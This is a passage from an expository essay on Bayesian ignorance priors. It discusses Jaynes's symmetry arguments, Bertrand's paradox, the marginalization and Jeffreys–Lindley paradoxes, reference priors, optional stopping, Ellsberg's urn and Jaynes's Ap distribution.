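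Drory stood a thin pointed stick upright on the circumference and let it fall. The experiment was a response to people who think that tossing a straw is the natural way to choose a chord, since the straw is the chord and a dart only marks a point. In 700 releases the stick fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords were longer than the side of the triangle, a share of 0.339, which is close to 1/3. If the probability were 1/2, we would expect about 180.

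Jaynes could reply that the stick needs a circle before anybody can choose a chord, whereas a straw's line lies across the floor whether or not there is a circle. This difference explains why the straws and the stick obey different rules, but it doesn't show that "draw a chord at random" refers to the straws. Drory concludes that Jaynes had the order backwards, because the choice of an experiment came first and the symmetries described that experiment. On this view the method is still useful. If we know that the straws come from a careless toss, it isn't obvious which quantity to treat as uniform, but Jaynes's argument finds the whole distribution of chord lengths before anybody has thrown a straw.

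*The Principles of Probability* (2025) takes a similar position on the principle of indifference. Its formal version of the principle requires only that the chord's distribution stay the same when we rotate the circle, which is consistent with any probability from 0 to 1 that the chord is long.

One proposal is to be indifferent between the ways of choosing a chord and average over all of them. Shackel argues that the paradox then recurs, because there are also many ways to spread probability over the ways of choosing. Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, defends an average that he and Diederik Aerts proposed in 2014. For a stick, they cut the range of possible distances into cells of equal length. With two cells, one way of tossing puts every stick in the left cell, another puts every stick in the right cell, and a third spreads them evenly.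 The average of the three gives each cell probability 1/2. Sassoli de Bianchi proves that the average is uniform for any weighting of the ways of tossing that doesn't favour one cell over another of the same length. This answers part of Shackel's objection, since we don't have to choose a particular weighting.

But the proof depends on cutting the range into equal lengths. For two pebbles that land on the circumference, we would cut the circumference instead and get 1/3, and for one pebble inside the circle we would cut the area and get 1/4. Sassoli de Bianchi also proves that no probability distribution stays the same both when we swap equal cells and when we change the cells' lengths arbitrarily. We can't learn which cells are equal by averaging, so we have to get that from a description of what somebody is throwing. He takes this to support his division of Bertrand's question into an easy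 problem, what the object is, and a hard one, what "at random" means once we know. But the choice between 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 depends on the easy problem.

### Water and wine

Richard von Mises posed a puzzle about a glass containing water and wine, at least half of it wine. What is the probability that at least three-quarters is wine? If the share of wine is equally likely to be anywhere between 1/2 and 1, the answer is 1/2. We could also describe the mixture by its ratio of water to wine, which is between 0 and 1. At least three-quarters wine means a ratio of at most 1/3, so if the ratio is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the answer is 1/3.

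Jaynes admitted that he did not see how to apply his method to this problem. He suggested that the problem leaves so much unspecified that it has too many symmetries for any distribution to satisfy them all, and that this may be a more useful description than the usual complaint that it specifies too little to determine an answer. He still thought that, as a matter of courtesy, we should presume that a problem has a definite answer until somebody proves otherwise, but he could not say in general which problems do. Norton points out that Jaynes dropped this admission when he worked the paper into his textbook, although he had not found a solution. There he wrote instead that "complete initial ignorance" is too vague to define a problem.

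Norton's own version of the puzzle is more favourable to Jaynes. Suppose the ratio of water to wine, x, is between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water, 1/x, is then in the same range, and we can exchange the words "water" and "wine" without changing what we know. A flat prior for x gives probability 1/3 that there is more wine than water, while a flat prior for 1/x gives 2/3, so the principle of indifference fails. The symmetry between problems gives the sensible answer of 1/2, but it does not determine much else about the prior. A density proportional to 1/x satisfies it, but so does every other density that gives x and 1/x the same distribution, including one that makes a nearly equal mixture almost certain.

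If we know still less, we have more symmetries, and they begin to conflict. Norton considers a quantity x about which we know only that it is between 0 and 1. We could describe it just as well by

y = 1 − x

or by

z = 1 − √(2x − x²)

Like x, both y and z run from 0 to 1, and applying either change twice brings us back to x. If we are completely ignorant, all three should have the same prior. Now y is greater than 0.5 exactly when x is less than 0.5, so x is as likely to be less than 0.5 as greater than 0.5. But z is greater than 0.134 exactly when x is less than 0.5, so x is also as likely to be less than 0.5 as greater than 0.134. It follows that x is as likely to be greater than 0.134 as greater than 0.5, which leaves no probability for the values between 0.134 and 0.5. Repeating the argument with other numbers in place of 0.5 leaves none for any value of x.

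Describing a length, a rate or a share of wine by z is contrived. But a person who objects to z for this reason must have some idea of what x is, so they are not completely ignorant of it.

### What the symmetries already contain

For reasons like these, *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), a review of alternatives to Bayesian statistics, calls it impossible to describe ignorance by a probability. Jaynes thought that refusing to discuss complete ignorance was as absurd as rejecting Euclid's geometry because physical points don't exist. But in his own account, ignorance requires knowing certain things. He wrote that when there are enough symmetries to fix the prior, specifying them is "an exhaustive description of a state of knowledge". Someone who uses 1/λ for the telephone calls knows that λ is a rate and that no unit of time is special for it. Someone who answers 1/2 to Bertrand's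 question knows that a straw fell without regard to the circle.

Choosing symmetries therefore brings in knowledge. Jaynes could accept this, because his claim that the same knowledge should lead to the same probabilities doesn't require deriving probabilities from no knowledge at all. The difficulty is in saying which symmetries a given body of information implies. The method determines the prior, or nearly does, only when people can agree on the symmetries, as they can for a rate in unknown units but not for the glass of wine.

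Seidenfeld's example of a hollow cube shows that the difficulty can arise even when we know exactly what we are measuring. We can find the cube's size by cutting a rod to fit its edge and measuring the rod, or by filling the cube with liquid and measuring the liquid. Suppose that each method has errors of a known typical size, whatever the size of the cube. With the rod, μ, the value around which readings scatter, is the unknown edge. Shifting the zero of the scale gives an equivalent problem, so the ignorance prior is flat for the edge. With the liquid, μ is the unknown volume, and the same argument gives a prior that is flat for the volume. The two priors conflict, because a prior that is flat for the volume is four times as dense at an edge of 20 centimetres as at an edge of 10.

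If the rod gives an edge length of 10 centimetres with a typical error of 1 centimetre, the flat prior for the edge leads to an estimate of 10.0 centimetres, and the flat prior for the volume leads to about 10.2. Someone who plans to use both methods has to choose between these priors, and the cube's properties don't determine the choice. The prior 1/λ would have the same form for the edge and the volume, but its derivation assumes that the scale can be changed freely, and here the known error of 1 centimetre fixes a scale.

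Jaynes might answer that the method of measurement is part of the information and can affect the prior. But we learn nothing about the cube's size from knowing which instrument is in the cupboard, and we know about both instruments before we use either.

In *Resurrecting Logical Probability*, Franklin defends the view that evidence supports a hypothesis to a definite degree, and he offers several replies to paradoxes of this kind. One is that in real cases, people who disagree about priors usually have different background information. This fits Bertrand's chord, where one person is picturing straws and another darts, but not the cube, where one person with the same information gets both priors. He also replies that priors are often imprecise or carry little weight, so disagreement about them doesn't matter within limits. This does help with the cube. If the rod's typical error is a millimetre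 instead of a centimetre, the two estimates differ by only about 0.002 centimetres. A scientist can be content with that, but anyone who relies on this reply gives up the claim that the information fixes a single prior.

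## Ignorance priors in statistical practice

Most Bayesian statisticians accept the view of de Finetti and Savage that a prior expresses personal opinion, but they usually take their priors from a formula, as Kass and Wasserman noted in their 1996 review, *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*. Eliciting a prior from an expert takes work, and the statistician has to start again for each new problem. Petrus Mikkola and colleagues surveyed the available tools in 2024 and concluded that usable ones were still a fairly long way off. Statisticians therefore often use priors meant to represent ignorance, and they have found problems with these priors that the symmetry arguments did not reveal.

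### Priors with an infinite total

The prior 1/λ for the rate of telephone calls is improper because it gives equal weight to every interval over which λ doubles, and there are infinitely many such intervals. A flat prior over all real numbers does the same with intervals of equal length. The total probability cannot be 1, because infinitely many equal probabilities add up to zero if each is zero and to infinity if each is positive.

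When an ignorance prior is improper, the cause is its unbounded range, not symmetry alone. If we spin a needle and know nothing about the spin, every direction should be equally likely, but the total is finite because the directions only go round once. Wallstrom (2007), in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law*, points out that many of the symmetries that matter in statistics are unbounded. Maximum entropy has the same problem, since Jaynes wanted to use the priors derived from these symmetries as its reference measures.

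An improper prior often does no harm. Suppose an instrument's readings scatter in a bell curve around the true value θ with a standard deviation of 1, and we get a single reading x. A flat prior for θ gives a posterior whose total probability is 1, a bell curve centred on x. A bell-curve prior with a standard deviation of 100 would lead to nearly the same conclusion.

An improper prior does not always give a proper posterior. If we use the prior 1/λ for the rate of telephone calls and no calls come in ten minutes, the posterior has infinite weight near a rate of zero. We could restrict the prior to rates above some minimum, but the lower we set the minimum, the more certain we would become that the phone almost never rings. After a single call, the posterior is proper and the minimum hardly matters.

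For improper priors, Jaynes's policy of starting from finite sets means doing the whole calculation with a proper prior, then widening that prior to see whether the answer converges. Taraldsen and Lindqvist (2010), in *Improper Priors Are Not Improper*, discuss an example of what can go wrong if we start with the infinite set. A prize is equally likely to be in any box in two endless columns, so the probability that it is in the left column seems to be 1/2. If we split the right column into one column of its odd-numbered boxes and another of its even-numbered boxes, there are three endless columns of equally likely boxes. The probability for the left column now seems to be 1/3, although that column has not changed.

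Taraldsen and Lindqvist relax Kolmogorov's axioms to allow an infinite total probability. Every column then has infinite weight, and the probability that the prize is in a particular column is undefined until we learn which row it is in. Given the row, the probability is 1/2 in the first arrangement and 1/3 in the second. These answers don't conflict, because a row contains different boxes in each arrangement.

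### Two physicists and a stopwatch

In 1973 the statisticians Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek described a more serious difficulty, which they called the marginalization paradox and which arises in ordinary statistical problems. One of their simplest examples involves two waiting times and an instrument whose unit nobody knows.

Nora and Felix are comparing two radioactive samples, A and B. They know that the average wait for a decay in B is either the same as in A or nine times as long, and they give each possibility a probability of 1/2. Nora times one decay from each sample on a stopwatch that counts in unknown units. The wait for B is three times as long as the wait for A.

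Let θ be the ratio of the average waits, which is 1 or 9, and let φ be the rate of decay in B per unit of the stopwatch. The probability density of waits x and y is

θφ² e^(−φ(θx + y))

Nora knows nothing about φ, so she gives it a flat prior and integrates over all its values. The result is proportional to θ/(θx + y)³. Since y = 3x, this is proportional to θ/(θ + 3)³, which is 1/64 if θ = 1 and 1/192 if θ = 9. Nora's probability that the samples are alike is therefore 0.75.

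Felix hears only that the second wait was three times the first. The unit of the stopwatch cancels out of the ratio, so he doesn't need a prior for φ. The density of the ratio z is θ/(θ + z)². When z is 3, this is 1/16 for both values of θ, so Felix's probability stays at 1/2.

Nora would have reached 0.75 from any pair of readings in which the second was three times the first. She seems to have used only information that Felix also had, yet they disagree. Dawid, Stone and Zidek blamed her improper prior, arguing that a proper one could not have led to this disagreement.

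Jaynes argued in *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (1994), another draft chapter of his textbook, that Nora and Felix have different information because she has included a prior for φ and he hasn't. Their disagreement looks like a contradiction only when the notation omits the information I. He also pointed out that with a proper prior for φ, Nora's answer would depend on the actual readings as well as their ratio. This is reasonable, since anyone with some idea of the unit can learn something from how long the waits were. Felix would then have no reason to expect her to agree with him.

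Nora's flat prior does affect the answer. If she had used a flat prior for the rate in A instead of the rate in B, she would have reached a probability of 0.75 that the samples were different. With the prior 1/φ, which Jaynes had derived from the two clocks, she gets 1/2, the same as Felix. Jaynes thought this kind of agreement was by far the most important discovery in the affair. If adding an extra unknown with a given prior leaves our conclusions unchanged, that prior must carry no information about the question. He hoped this would define complete ignorance without any appeal to symmetry or entropy.

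Stone, Dawid and Zidek, in *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?*, answered by asking what Nora's calculation approximates. No real stopwatch could have just any unit, so a flat prior is at best a stand-in for a proper one. Suppose that her prior for φ is really λe^(−λφ), which is almost flat when λ is small. If we hold the readings fixed and make λ smaller and smaller, her answer does approach 0.75. But a person with this prior expects φ to be roughly 1/λ, and so expects the waits to be very short when λ is small. What matters is the size of the first wait compared with λ. Call this w. The posterior is proportional to

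θ / [1 + w(θ + 3)]³

and the probability distribution of w is the same for every λ. If the samples are alike, w is as likely to be above 1 as below it, and a w of 1 gives a probability of 0.66 that they are alike. If the average wait is nine times as long in B, the halfway point for w is 1/9, which gives a probability of 0.32. The answer is near 0.75 only if w is very large, and making λ smaller doesn't make that any more likely.

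Stone and his colleagues also offered to bet against anyone who trusted Nora's method. Suppose we simulate many pairs of samples, half of them alike, and select those where the second wait was about three times the first. The samples will be alike in half of these cases, whatever unit the stopwatch uses, so Nora would pay 75 cents for tickets worth 50 cents on average.

This is a good answer to Jaynes's claim that both inferences are valid. He was right to blame the flat prior, and the prior 1/φ solves the problem in this example. But "different information" overstates what Nora has, because making a proper prior flatter in this way doesn't lead to her answer for the readings she should expect.

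Wallstrom (2003), in *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors*, thinks that Jaynes correctly traced the paradox to careless use of infinity but did not entirely succeed in explaining it by differences in prior information. Wallstrom objects to an earlier step, the inference that because Nora's answer depends only on the ratio, she would give the same answer if she knew only the ratio. To justify this inference, she would have to add up over all the readings with that ratio. Their total weight under her prior is infinite, so she would have to cancel one infinite quantity against another. Without this inference, there is no contradiction. Taraldsen and Lindqvist's axioms also prevent Nora from conditioning on the ratio alone, but this leaves her unable to draw any conclusion from it, while Felix has drawn a good one.

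### Two kinds of limit

Jaynes and his critics agreed that an improper prior must represent a limit of proper ones. Wallstrom (2007) argues that they differed over what kind of limit to use, and illustrates this with an example of Stone's.

A reading x again scatters in a bell curve around θ with a standard deviation of 1, but this time the prior is e^(aθ), which keeps growing as θ gets larger. Nobody would choose this prior, but it shows in a simple form what realistic priors can do in more complicated problems. Bayes's theorem gives

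e^(−(θ − x)²/2) × e^(aθ), which is proportional to e^(−(θ − x − a)²/2)

The posterior is therefore a bell curve centred on x + a.

We can approach this prior through proper ones. A bell curve centred on an with variance n is proportional to e^(aθ − θ²/2n), and the second term in the exponent fades away as n grows. With this proper prior, the centre of the posterior is

n(x + a)/(n + 1)

If we hold x fixed and let n grow, the centre approaches x + a, the same value that Bayes's theorem gave for the improper prior. Jeffreys and Jaynes took limits in this way.

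Now let a be 2 and n be 100. The prior is centred on 200 with a standard deviation of 10, so a person who holds it expects x to be near 200. If x is exactly 200, their posterior is centred on 100 × 202/101 = 200, which is x, not x + a. If x is 0, the posterior is centred on 1.98, very close to x + a, but a reading of 0 would astonish this person because it is about 20 standard deviations from what they expected. Increasing n moves the expected readings even further from 0.

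Stone therefore proposed a stricter test. We calculate how far the limiting posterior is from the exact one, average this distance over the readings that the proper prior leads us to expect, and require the average to shrink to zero. The limiting posterior that passes is a bell curve centred on x. Putting e^(aθ) into Bayes's theorem gives a different posterior.

Jaynes held x fixed because he thought inference should depend on the data we have and not on data we might have had. But Stone is asking whether an approximation is close to the exact answer for the people it is supposed to help, not judging a method by its average performance over imaginary data. An approximation that works only when something nearly impossible has happened doesn't help those people.

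Wallstrom shows that the marginalization paradox disappears if we accept only limits that pass Stone's test, but he finds strong signs that such limits rarely exist. They exist when we are ignorant only of the location or scale of something, and there they agree with Jaynes's priors, which explains why those priors work so well in everyday problems. In problems with many related measurements, such as estimating how the sizes of several body parts vary together, the limits that correspond to the full symmetry appear not to exist. Wallstrom concludes that Stone's test makes Jaynes's program workable only in "a very limited domain".

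### Testing an exact value

Very wide priors cause a different problem when we ask whether θ has one particular value, such as whether a drug has exactly no effect. Suppose we give θ = 0 a probability of 1/2 and spread the other half over a bell curve centred on 0. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 10 and we get a reading of 4, the odds are about 270 to 1 against θ being 0. With a standard deviation of 10,000, the same reading gives odds of more than 3 to 1 *in favour* of θ being 0. The estimate of θ if it isn't 0 hardly changes, from 3.96 with the narrower prior to 4.00 with the wider one.

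The wide prior loses because it spreads its probability over so many values that almost none of it is near 4. If we widen it enough, the odds will favour 0 whatever the reading. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, sees nothing paradoxical about it, because someone who is completely undecided about the alternative has no grounds for choosing it over a value that was singled out in advance. He concludes that we should never use improper priors to test exact values.

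Jeffreys used a flat prior to estimate an unknown mean, but to test whether the mean was 0, he used a proper one, the Cauchy distribution, which resembles a bell curve with long tails. So his prior depended on the question as well as on what he knew.

Working statisticians rarely worry about these paradoxes now. In December 2024, a doctoral student asked Andrew Gelman, a leading Bayesian statistician at Columbia University, whether anyone had fully resolved the marginalization paradox. Gelman answered in a blog post, *The marginalization or Jeffreys-Lindley paradox*, that he considered it already resolved, and he linked to two posts about testing exact values. A commenter pointed out that testing exact values is a separate problem.

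### A prior that depends on the experiment

In 1946 Jeffreys proposed a general rule for priors that would give the same answer however we describe the unknown quantity, so that nobody would have to choose between a car's time and its speed. The rule uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply an experiment can be expected to distinguish a value from its close neighbours. It is the average square of the slope of the logarithm of the likelihood. For one trial with probability θ of success, the slope is 1/θ after a success and −1/(1 − θ) after a failure, so the information is

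θ × 1/θ² + (1 − θ) × 1/(1 − θ)² = 1/[θ(1 − θ)]

Jeffreys made the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. If we replace θ with another parameter, such as the odds θ/(1 − θ), the square root changes just as a probability density must, so we get the same probabilities.

For a series of trials, we multiply the information by the expected number of trials. If an experimenter plans 12 trials, this number doesn't depend on θ, and the prior is proportional to

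θ^(−1/2) × (1 − θ)^(−1/2)

If the experimenter plans to stop at the third success, the expected number of trials is 3/θ, and the prior is proportional to

θ^(−1) × (1 − θ)^(−1/2)

Suppose that the third success comes on the twelfth trial. The likelihood is proportional to θ³(1 − θ)⁹ whether the plan was to do 12 trials or to stop at the third success. But Jeffreys's rule gives a different prior for each plan, so the posterior mean is 3.5/13, or about 0.27, under the first plan and 3/12.5, or 0.24, under the second. The prior that Jaynes proposed for the chemist's jar gives 0.25 under both. For the rate λ of telephone calls, Jeffreys's rule likewise gives the prior 1/√λ if we listen for a fixed time and 1/λ if we wait for a fixed number of calls.

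The dependence of Jeffreys's prior on the stopping plan is hard to accept if a prior describes what somebody knows about θ, because deciding when to stop an experiment doesn't teach anybody anything about θ. A plan to wait for three successes may suggest that the experimenter doesn't think successes are extremely rare, but that would be a reason to give small values of θ less weight, and Jeffreys's rule gives them more. The rule makes better sense as a description of the experiment, since it gives equal weight to ranges of θ in which the experiment can distinguish about the same number of values.

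### Deciding when to stop

In his 1990 paper, Jaynes argued that an experimenter's private plans should not affect the conclusion. He imagined two medical researchers who test the same treatment in different hospitals and both report 70 cures in 100 patients. One had always planned to stop at 100 patients. The other, a zealot whose reputation depended on the treatment, had planned to continue until the data showed a cure rate definitely above 60 percent.

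Under either plan, the probability of the results is proportional to θ⁷⁰(1 − θ)³⁰, where θ is the cure rate. If the researchers start with the same prior, they must end with the same posterior. This follows the likelihood principle, which says that data affect our conclusions only through the likelihood. Orthodox methods violate it because they depend on results the researcher might have got but didn't. Jaynes pointed out that if a dozen physicists agreed to end an experiment at a certain point, each for a different private reason, the orthodox view would require them to publish a dozen different analyses.

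Jeffreys's rule also makes the prior depend on the stopping plan. With this much data, the effect is tiny for simple plans. Stopping at the seventieth cure gives a posterior mean of 0.697, and stopping at the hundredth patient gives 0.698. The zealot's plan is a bigger problem because the trial may never end if the true cure rate is below 60 percent. The expected number of patients is then infinite, and the rule gives no prior.

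Citing Savage, Jaynes argued that it is practically impossible for the zealot to reach a false conclusion on purpose just by choosing when to stop, without being dishonest. For example, we can compare the hypothesis that the cure rate is exactly 50 percent with the hypothesis that it is unknown, using a flat prior for the unknown rate. A result of 70 cures in 100 favours the unknown rate by about 430 to 1. If the true rate is 50 percent, these odds behave like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one dollar has at most one chance in 430 of ever having 430 dollars, so the zealot has at most one chance in 430 of ever getting such strong evidence for a false conclusion, however long the trial runs.

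But Jaynes also claimed that the zealot would hardly ever get an interval that strongly excluded the true value, even by sampling "to the end of time". This is too strong. Consider repeated measurements of a quantity, analysed with a flat prior. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that a researcher who checks the 95 percent interval after every measurement has about a 37 percent chance of seeing it exclude the true value at least once in the first 100 checks. The chance approaches certainty as the measurements continue. (It would take an absurdly long time to reach an interval as misleading as 70 ± 5 percent for a true rate of 50.)

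If someone holds a proper prior and the true values vary as it describes, their 95 percent intervals will contain the truth 95 percent of the time, whatever rule they use to stop collecting data. But a default prior may not describe anyone's expectations, so this protection may not apply.

In the 2010s, as many psychologists began to use default priors, they debated whether Bayesian odds stay reliable when researchers stop collecting data as soon as the evidence looks good. In 2014 Jeffrey Rouder ran simulations in which odds of ten to one meant that the favoured hypothesis was true in about ten cases out of eleven, even with this kind of stopping. Rianne de Heide and Peter Grünwald varied these simulations in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2021), noting that Rouder had drawn the true effects from the same prior that he used in the analysis. When they gave the effect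 a fixed size instead, the odds were no longer reliable, and stopping early could change how far off the odds were.

De Heide and Grünwald found that the reliability of a default prior depends on where it comes from. Priors based on symmetry, such as 1/σ for an unknown spread that both hypotheses share, cause no trouble. With Allard Hendriksen, they proved that a researcher who uses such priors and stops when the odds reach 430 to 1 against the hypothesis of no effect has at most one chance in 430 of being misled if that hypothesis is true. Priors for the effect itself that people choose for convenience are less reliable. The worst are priors that depend on the design of the experiment, as Jeffreys's do. A researcher who plans 12 trials but decides after the tenth to wait for one more success would have to change the prior partway through the experiment.

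These results support part of Jaynes's view. His symmetry priors for location and scale don't depend on the stopping plan, and they do well by standards he didn't care about. But much of the practical work on default priors has moved towards priors that depend on the experiment and the question.

### From ignorance to convention

Jeffreys changed his mind about whether there is only one right prior. In 1931 he wrote that a statement has only one probability on given data, and that anyone who assigns a different one is "simply wrong". By 1955 he thought there might be many equally good methods for choosing priors, and that people could settle on one by international agreement, as they do with units of measurement. He still believed there was a state of initial ignorance, but when Savage remarked that nobody had managed to define "know nothing" precisely, Jeffreys asked who needed a definition.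 Kass and Wasserman therefore reject the common claim that Jeffreys recognized only one right distribution.

The most developed modern approach is the theory of reference priors, which José Bernardo introduced in 1979 and later extended with James Berger. Bernardo considered how much we could expect to learn by repeating an experiment until we knew the unknown quantity perfectly. He measured this by how far the data would move us from the prior to the posterior, using a quantity closely related to entropy, and chose the prior that maximizes this missing information. When there is only one unknown quantity, this prior is ordinarily the same as the one given by Jeffreys's general rule, so it also depends on the stopping plan.

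Reference priors can differ from those given by Jeffreys's general rule when there are several unknowns. Suppose a laboratory weighs each of 1,000 objects twice on the same balance to estimate the typical error σ. The unknowns are σ and the 1,000 true weights. Applying Jeffreys's general rule to all of them at once gives the prior 1/σ¹⁰⁰¹, which favours small errors so strongly that the estimate of σ² is only about half the true value. Weighing more objects doesn't help, because each new object adds another factor of 1/σ to the prior. Jeffreys knew that his rule behaved badly in such cases, and recommended treating location parameters, here the true weights, separately. That gives the prior 1/σ. Berger and Bernardo's reference-prior method gives the same prior by treating σ as the quantity of interest and the weights as nuisance parameters. With this prior, the estimate approaches the true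 value as the number of objects grows.

The reference prior depends on which quantity we want to estimate. For a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is 1/σ for estimating either μ or σ. For estimating the ratio μ/σ, which measures the size of a signal relative to the noise, it is 1/σ divided by √(σ² + μ²/2). A scientist who wants to report all three quantities would need two priors for the same state of knowledge.

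Defenders of reference priors think this is unavoidable, because a prior that looks harmless for one question can be very informative about another. Charles Stein gave an example in 1959. Suppose we measure 100 quantities once each, with errors of standard deviation 1, and use a flat prior for each quantity. If every true value is 1, the sum of their squares is 100. The squared readings will add up to about 200, because of the errors. The posterior for the sum adds another 100 for our uncertainty, so it is centred on about 300, with a standard deviation of about 32. The flat prior is reasonable for any one quantity, but it makes us nearly certain that the sum of squares is far above its true value.

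Berger, Bernardo and Dongchu Sun have also looked for single priors that work reasonably well for many questions at once, though Jaynes would have wanted to know what information such a prior describes. They published several methods for finding such compromises in 2015 and collected much of the theory in a 2024 book, *Objective Bayesian Inference*.

These statisticians often defend their priors by how well they perform in repeated use. For a single unknown quantity, intervals based on Jeffreys's prior contain the true value almost exactly as often as they should. The discrepancy shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, compared with 1/√n for most other priors. Berger and Bernardo have used such comparisons to choose between candidate priors. This is reasonable if a prior is a tool for getting reliable results, but Jaynes thought long-run performance answered "a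 lesser problem". The justification for reference priors therefore differs from the one he wanted, and their defenders don't claim that a state of ignorance has one correct description. Telba Irony and Nozer Singpurwalla titled their 1997 dialogue with Bernardo *Non-informative priors do not exist*.

Kass and Wasserman consider formal rules reasonable when there is plenty of data. They warn that it is dangerous to trust any default when the data are few compared with the number of unknowns, which is when people most need a good prior.

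Gelman and others prefer weakly informative priors, which are proper and deliberately contain less information than the statistician has. Suppose all ten patients who take a drug recover, while only five out of ten recover without it. We want to estimate the odds ratio, which is the odds of recovery with the drug divided by the odds without it. A flat prior for its logarithm gives an improper posterior, because the data are compatible with arbitrarily large ratios. In 2008 Gelman and colleagues recommended a Cauchy prior for the logarithm in problems like this, centred on 0 with a scale of 2.5. It gives a probability of 1/2 to odds ratios between about 1/12 and 12, so it allows for very large effects but makes them unusual.

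A prior like this expresses the knowledge that treatments seldom multiply the odds of recovery by a thousand. That makes it closer to Jaynes's idea of a prior than a formula that depends on when the experiment will stop is. But a scale of 2 or 3 would fit the same knowledge just as well, and Gelman's group offered 2.5 as a sensible default, not as the only value the information allows.

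## Having no idea versus knowing the chances are even

Ada has tossed a coin 2,000 times, and it landed heads 1,000 times. Ben has never seen his coin land, and for all he knows it may be biased either way by any amount. Both give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss. Jaynes held that a probability describes what somebody knows, but Ada and Ben have the same probability even though Ada knows far more about her coin than Ben does about his.

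Peirce argued in 1878 that we need two numbers to describe a belief properly, one for the probability and one for the amount of knowledge behind it. Keynes later called the second quantity the weight of the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) quotes Keynes's remark that new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but "something seems to have increased in either case".

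Popper used the same point to attack the idea that probabilities describe knowledge. Suppose we hear that an unfamiliar coin has landed heads in almost exactly half of a million tosses. This is excellent evidence about the coin, but the probability of heads was 1/2 before the report and is still 1/2 after it. If evidence bears on a statement only when it changes the statement's probability, the million tosses have no bearing on the next one, which Popper thought was absurd.

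### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg devised a set of choices that shows whether people care about weight when they bet. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each bet pays a dollar if a marble drawn from the urn is one of certain colours.

| Bet | Pays if the marble is |
|---|---|
| I | red |
| II | blue |
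| III | red or yellow |
| IV | blue or yellow |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. If they are betting on what they think is more probable, the first choice means they think red is more probable than blue. The second means they think "blue or yellow" is more probable than "red or yellow", and so that blue is more probable than red. No probabilities for the three colours fit both choices. Someone who gave each colour a probability of 1/3 would not care which bet they got in either pair.

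The popular bets are the ones with known chances of winning, 1/3 for I and 2/3 for IV. Later experiments suggest that fewer people choose this way than economists had assumed, and the pattern doesn't show that those who do are right. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied in 1961 that we can remove the effect of the unknown proportion by tossing a fair coin to choose between blue and yellow. The probability of winning is then half of 60/90, or 1/3, whatever the mixture, which is the same as for red.

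Raiffa's trick works only if we can choose the colour. If the person offering the bet has chosen blue, they may know that the urn holds few blue marbles. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that people bring this everyday suspicion to laboratory experiments. A Bayesian with precise probabilities who shared the suspicion could make the same choices as they do.

### Pennies and life on Mars

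Jaynes replies to the objection in *The Ap distribution and rule of succession* (2003), a chapter of his textbook. He compares a penny that he has examined and found honest with the claim that there was once life on Mars, and gives both a probability of 1/2. If the penny landed tails five times in a row, he would still say 1/2, but one new fact about Mars could change his mind completely. On this view, the extra knowledge behind a probability affects how much the probability changes with new information.

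To represent this, Jaynes introduced a proposition Aₚ for every number p between 0 and 1. It means "whatever else you may have been told, the probability of A is p", so that

P(A|AₚE) = p

for any other evidence E. The robot then spreads its probability over these propositions, with a density f(p) that depends on what it knows. The sum and product rules give

P(A|E) = ∫ P(A|AₚE) f(p) dp = ∫ p f(p) dp

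The probability of A is therefore the average of p. Ada's density is a narrow spike at 1/2, while Ben's might be flat from 0 to 1. Both densities have mean 1/2, so Ada and Ben give A the same probability.

Suppose each coin now lands heads 8 times in 10 tosses. Using Bayes's theorem, the robot multiplies f(p) by the probability of the data given Aₚ, which is proportional to p⁸(1 − p)², and then takes the new average of p. Ben's flat density gives 9/12, or 0.75. Ada's density, equivalent to 1,000 heads and 1,000 tails, gives 1,008/2,010, or about 0.501.

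The variance v of the density, its average squared distance from the mean m, determines how far one toss can move the probability. One head moves it from m to m + v/m. Ben's variance is 1/12, so his first head takes him from 1/2 to 2/3. Ada's is about 0.000125, so she moves to 0.50025. Porta Mana, Månsson and Björk (2007), in *The Laplace-Jaynes approach to induction*, add a trickster's coin that always lands the same way, though we don't know which. Half of the density is at 0 and half at 1, so the variance is 1/4. One head then moves the probability from 1/2 to 1.

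Before they see any more tosses, Ada and Ben also differ on the probability that the next two will both land heads. This probability is the average of p², which is 1/3 for Ben and almost exactly 1/4 for Ada. This answers Popper, because the report of a million tosses leaves the probability of one head at 1/2 but, for someone in Ben's position, lowers the probability of two heads from 1/3 to almost exactly 1/4.

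Jaynes also used the density to summarize what his robot had learned. Without it, the robot would have to search everything it had ever learned each time it got a new problem, and the search would take longer as the robot aged. Ada's robot can keep only the density and forget the 2,000 tosses.

However, the density doesn't measure what Keynes meant by weight. Suppose Ada learns that somebody may have swapped her coin for one from a joke shop. She now has more evidence, so its weight has increased, but her density becomes wider and the next few tosses will change her beliefs more.

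Jaynes's answer also gives no reason for the usual choices in Ellsberg's problem. For a single bet only the average matters, so the robot values a bet on either coin equally. For a series of bets, it would prefer Ben's coin if it could choose a side each time. It would win the first bet with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 2/3 by backing whichever side came up first. With Ada's coin it could do hardly better than 1/2 on either toss.

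### Is this chance under another name?

It is surprising that Jaynes used a statement, Aₚ, that fixes the probability of heads whatever else anyone knows, because he held that every probability depends on somebody's information. Believers in objective chance describe chance in much the same way. The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1980 that if you know the chance of heads is p, your probability of heads should be p whatever else you know, unless you have information about the result itself. Jaynes's definition needs the same exception, because if Ada has seen the coin lying heads up, her probability of heads is 1 whichever Aₚ is true.

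The exception causes trouble for the Mars example. With a coin, we can distinguish evidence from other tosses, which changes the density, and a look at the result. Mars has no equivalent of other tosses, and a fossil would be information about the answer itself. If we allow such decisive evidence, only A₀ and A₁ can be true, and half the density belongs at each. The same would be true of a penny that Ada has tossed and covered with her hand. So a probability is stable only against a particular kind of evidence, and we have to specify which kind before the density can represent its stability.

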